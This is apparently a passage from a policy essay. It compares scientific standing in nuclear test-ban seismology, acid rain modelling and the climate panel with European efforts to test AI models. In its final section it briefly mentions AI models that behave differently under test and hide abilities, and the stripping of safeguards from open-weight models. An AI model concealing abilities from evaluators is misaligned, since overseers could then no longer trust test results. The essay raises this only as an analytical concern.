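Those instruments helped to settle a dispute between the superpowers. American officials suspected that the Soviet Union was breaking the 150-kiloton limit, because its explosions in Kazakhstan produced strong seismic signals. In 1988 each side set off an explosion of similar size while the other measured it on site. One Norwegian station recorded the American explosion at magnitude 5.1 and the Soviet one at 6.9. Because the magnitude scale is logarithmic, the Soviet signal was about 60 times stronger after allowing for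 distance. The old, stable rock in Kazakhstan transmitted the waves efficiently, while the younger rock at the American site in Nevada absorbed much of their energy. NORSAR's scientists had already found that another type of wave, less affected by this difference, gave better estimates, and these were consistent with the limit. Ringdal and colleagues write that the controversy then disappeared. They are describing their own achievement, but both governments could check it against the joint explosions.

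Expertise in measurement also helped during the negotiations. China wanted an extra underwater listening station north of Norway, but Russia would not accept one. NORSAR's representatives suggested using a seismic station on a Norwegian island instead, because island stations can pick up some waves that have travelled through the ocean. They chose Jan Mayen, and a station there is now part of the treaty's network. NORSAR was able to offer the station, which a delegate who knew only the published literature could not have done, though they might have thought of using an island station.

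But Norway depended heavily on American money. The US Defense Department's research agency, ARPA, paid to build and run NORSAR's first large array, a group of linked seismometers, and decided in 1976 to cut it from 22 clusters to seven. Sweden hosted one of the trial data centres, but NORSAR lacked the national funding to do the same. By the third trial the only centre was in the United States, though Sweden still chaired the Group. The American centre had about 50 full-time staff and cost an estimated $30 million a year.

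Under the final treaty, each member state judges for itself whether a suspicious event was a nuclear test. The organisation in Vienna supplies data and lists of events but does not accuse anyone. A country without seismologists therefore has to rely on another government's interpretation, even though it receives the same data. Agreed science reduced but did not remove the advantage of countries with their own testing capacity.

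A working verification system was not enough to bring the nuclear test ban into force. The treaty requires ratification by 44 named states, and eight of them had still not ratified it in 2021. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023.

The nuclear case fits the hypothesis that assessment and testing are complements, but it does not rule out the stricter view that assessment depends on testing. Sweden and Norway each had both experts and instruments, so neither shows what a country with experts but no instruments could have achieved.

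### Measuring acid rain

When power stations burn coal or oil that contains sulphur, they release sulphur dioxide. Wind can carry it hundreds of kilometres before it falls as acid rain or dry particles, damaging lakes and forests. Sweden and Norway suffered from pollution that came largely from other countries, so they could not solve the problem by cleaning up their own industry.

European countries first had to show where their acid rain came from. In the 1970s, countries on both sides of the Cold War divide set up a shared monitoring programme, EMEP. Its stations measured sulphur in air and rain, and its scientists combined emissions figures with weather data to estimate how much of each country's pollution landed in every other country. A government could dispute the estimate for its own emissions, but its neighbours could still measure the sulphur in their own rain.

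In 1985, 21 countries signed a protocol to cut sulphur emissions by at least 30 per cent by 1993. They could count either their total emissions or only the part that crossed their borders. Every party met the target. Critics objected that the percentage was arbitrary because it ignored how much damage a given tonne of sulphur caused. *Use of the RAINS model in acid rain negotiations in Europe* points out that the governments had agreed on the percentage without using any model that combined emissions, damage and cost.

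The International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA), near Vienna, was already developing such a model. The United States, the Soviet Union and ten other countries had founded the institute in 1972 to bring together scientists from East and West. Its acid rain project began in late 1983 and produced RAINS, a computer model that uses a country's energy use to estimate its sulphur emissions, where the sulphur will land, what harm it will do and how much prevention would cost. RAINS can also start from a chosen level of protection and find the cheapest set of cuts that would achieve it.

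### How RAINS linked emissions to damage

In an invented example of the method, Country A emits 1,000 kilotonnes of sulphur a year and Country B emits 400. Country B has a lake district that can absorb 0.6 grams of sulphur per square metre each year without lasting harm, a limit scientists call the critical load.

Monitoring and weather data show how much sulphur reaches the lakes:

- Every 100 kilotonnes emitted in A adds 0.08 grams per square metre, so A contributes 0.8.
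- Every 100 kilotonnes emitted in B adds 0.10 grams, so B contributes 0.4.

The lakes therefore receive 1.2 grams, twice what they can absorb. B cannot protect them on its own, because 0.8 grams would still arrive from A even if B closed every power station. If both countries cut their emissions by 30 per cent, as in the 1985 protocol, the lakes would still receive 0.84 grams, more than they can absorb.

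Suppose A has old power stations and can remove sulphur for €200 a tonne, while B has already made the cheap improvements and would have to pay €600.

| Plan | A's cut | B's cut | Sulphur reaching the lakes | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cut by 30% | 300 kt | 120 kt | 0.84 g | €132 million |
| Both cut by 50% | 500 kt | 200 kt | 0.60 g | €220 million |
| Cheapest way to protect the lakes fully | 750 kt | 0 | 0.60 g | €150 million |
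| Cheapest way to close 60% of the gap | 450 kt | 0 | 0.84 g | €90 million |

The third plan protects the lakes as well as the second and saves €70 million, but A pays for all of it and B gets the benefit. The model can identify the cheapest plan, but the two governments can't use it to judge whether that plan is fair. They could agree that B should pay part of A's costs, or accept less protection. The last plan gives the lakes the same relief as a uniform 30 per cent cut at about two-thirds of the cost.

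The real negotiators faced the same choices with dozens of countries and many sensitive areas. According to an IIASA status report, the institute presented 11 scenarios in June 1992 to the expert group preparing the new sulphur protocol. Full protection was too expensive, so the negotiators were guided by a scenario that would close 60 per cent of the gap between actual deposition and the critical loads. The protocol they signed in Oslo in 1994 set a different target for each country. The UK, which had refused to sign the earlier protocol in 1985, accepted an 80 per cent cut from its 1980 level by 2010.

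IIASA's *The RAINS Model* describes RAINS as the first computer model at the centre of negotiations on a major environmental agreement. IIASA has an obvious interest in making this claim, but the shift from a uniform percentage cut in 1985 to separate national targets in 1994 supports it. The model did not make the cuts cheap or popular, however. British power companies were already moving from coal to gas, and a 1988 EU law limited emissions from large power stations, so the UK conceded less in 1994 than its headline figure suggests.

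IIASA gained standing, and governments later made it the official centre for this kind of modelling under the air pollution convention. It is harder to say which country gained standing. There is little sign that Austria gained influence by hosting the institute. Sweden and Norway got much of what they wanted, but through a model that used data from everyone and that no single country owned. That shared ownership probably made the results easier for the UK to accept than a Swedish calculation of the harm done by British power stations would have been.

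### Europe and the climate panel

The UN climate panel, which Ursula von der Leyen cited as a model for AI, reviews published research, as the International AI Safety Report does. Scientists from rich countries have always written a large part of its reports. In 2018 the panel chose 721 authors and editors for its sixth assessment and reported that 44 per cent came from developing countries and economies in transition. The other 56 per cent, about 400 people, came from western Europe, North America, Japan, Australia and New Zealand. Western Europe's share was therefore well below half, though Europeans were probably the largest group among the 400.

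Measured by the panel's leadership, the EU's part in the science was slightly smaller before its diplomatic success at Paris than before its failure at Copenhagen. The 2007 assessment, the latest available at Copenhagen, had six working-group co-chairs, including two from EU countries, Martin Parry of the UK and Bert Metz of the Netherlands. The next assessment, finished in 2014, had seven co-chairs, of whom only Ottmar Edenhofer of Germany was from the EU. Another, Thomas Stocker, was from Switzerland, which is not a member.

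At Copenhagen the EU wanted a binding treaty. It had already promised to cut its emissions by 20 per cent from the 1990 level by 2020, and offered 30 per cent if other rich countries committed to similar cuts. On the last day, President Barack Obama and the leaders of China, India, Brazil and South Africa settled the main terms of a much weaker accord without any European leader in the room. The full conference only "took note" of the accord rather than adopting it.

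European governments were absent from the decisive meeting, but they still influenced the accord. It recognised the scientific view that warming should stay below 2°C, a limit that EU governments had supported since 1996. The climate panel had assessed the effects of different levels of warming but had not chosen a limit. European governments had used its findings to argue for 2°C as a political target.

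In Paris in 2015, nearly 200 parties adopted a treaty. The EU had joined small island states and many African countries in the High Ambition Coalition, and the United States and Brazil joined later. The coalition pressed for a reference to 1.5°C and for regular reviews of national pledges, and the agreement includes both.

The science had become firmer in the meantime. In 2007 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change judged it "very likely", meaning a probability above 90 per cent, that human activity had caused most of the recent warming. By 2013 it had raised this to "extremely likely", or at least 95 per cent. This was a real advance, but hardly enough to explain why countries agreed on a treaty after earlier talks had failed.

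Several political changes mattered more. The United States and China had jointly announced their emissions targets in November 2014, which removed the largest obstacle. Countries now set their own targets instead of negotiating them, and most had submitted them before the conference opened. The EU gave up its demand that national targets be legally binding, which the US Senate would almost certainly have rejected. France used its diplomatic network to consult other governments for more than a year before the conference.

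The EU therefore gained standing partly by changing its demands and finding allies. Its role in the science was no greater than before, so the climate case counts against the idea that assessment alone can produce standing. Assessment still helped, because small islands, Germany and the United States could bargain over a temperature limit when they already accepted much the same account of what warming would do.

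### Where the comparison with AI fails

In all three fields, smaller states could produce first-hand evidence without permission from the country causing the problem. Sweden could record the tremors from Soviet nuclear tests, Norway could measure the British sulphur that fell on it, and any country with the right instruments can measure carbon dioxide in its own air.

A closed AI model gives off no such signal. Outsiders can query a public model only on the developer's terms and with its safeguards on, and they cannot test an unreleased one. Like Hagfors with its instruments disconnected, an AISI without access to Claude Mythos Preview would have had staff who knew how to test the model but nothing for them to measure.

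Models with published weights are an exception. Anyone with enough computing power can run such a model, remove its safeguards, repeat another laboratory's experiment and publish the results without asking the developer. This makes the study of these models much more like seismology, but only after the weights are published. By then other people have copies too, so evidence of danger comes too late to prevent the release.

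AI models also change much faster than the rock that seismic waves travel through. The seismologists' 1978 design was still the basis of the treaty's system 18 years later because rock still transmitted waves in the same way. AISI has had to replace its main types of cyber test within about three years. If a group took two decades to perfect a method for testing today's models, those models would be out of use by the time it finished.

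Seismologists faced a problem similar to that of AI models that behave differently under test, because a government might try to hide a nuclear explosion. It might set one off just after a large earthquake. In 1979 a Norwegian instrument happened to record a Soviet explosion of less than one kiloton about a minute after the start of a magnitude 5.8 earthquake in Kamchatka. The earthquake hid the explosion at low frequencies, but it stood out at higher ones. A government might also muffle an explosion in a large cavern. Later experiments confirmed a prediction from physics that the muffling would work less well at high frequencies. AI testers have no comparable theory for predicting what signs will reveal that a model is hiding an ability.

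States own nuclear weapons and can themselves promise to stop testing them, but private companies, mostly in the United States and China, own the leading AI models. A European government may therefore need the cooperation of both a company and the government that controls its exports.

The Group's members built and corrected their system using earthquakes, which no government needed to keep secret, years before the nuclear powers were ready to negotiate. European institutes could do the same with open-weight models by running the same tests in several countries, comparing the results and finding out why they differ. This would not give them access to closed models, but publishing the results would give developers and other governments a way to judge the AI Office, which had no testing record to show in spring 2026.
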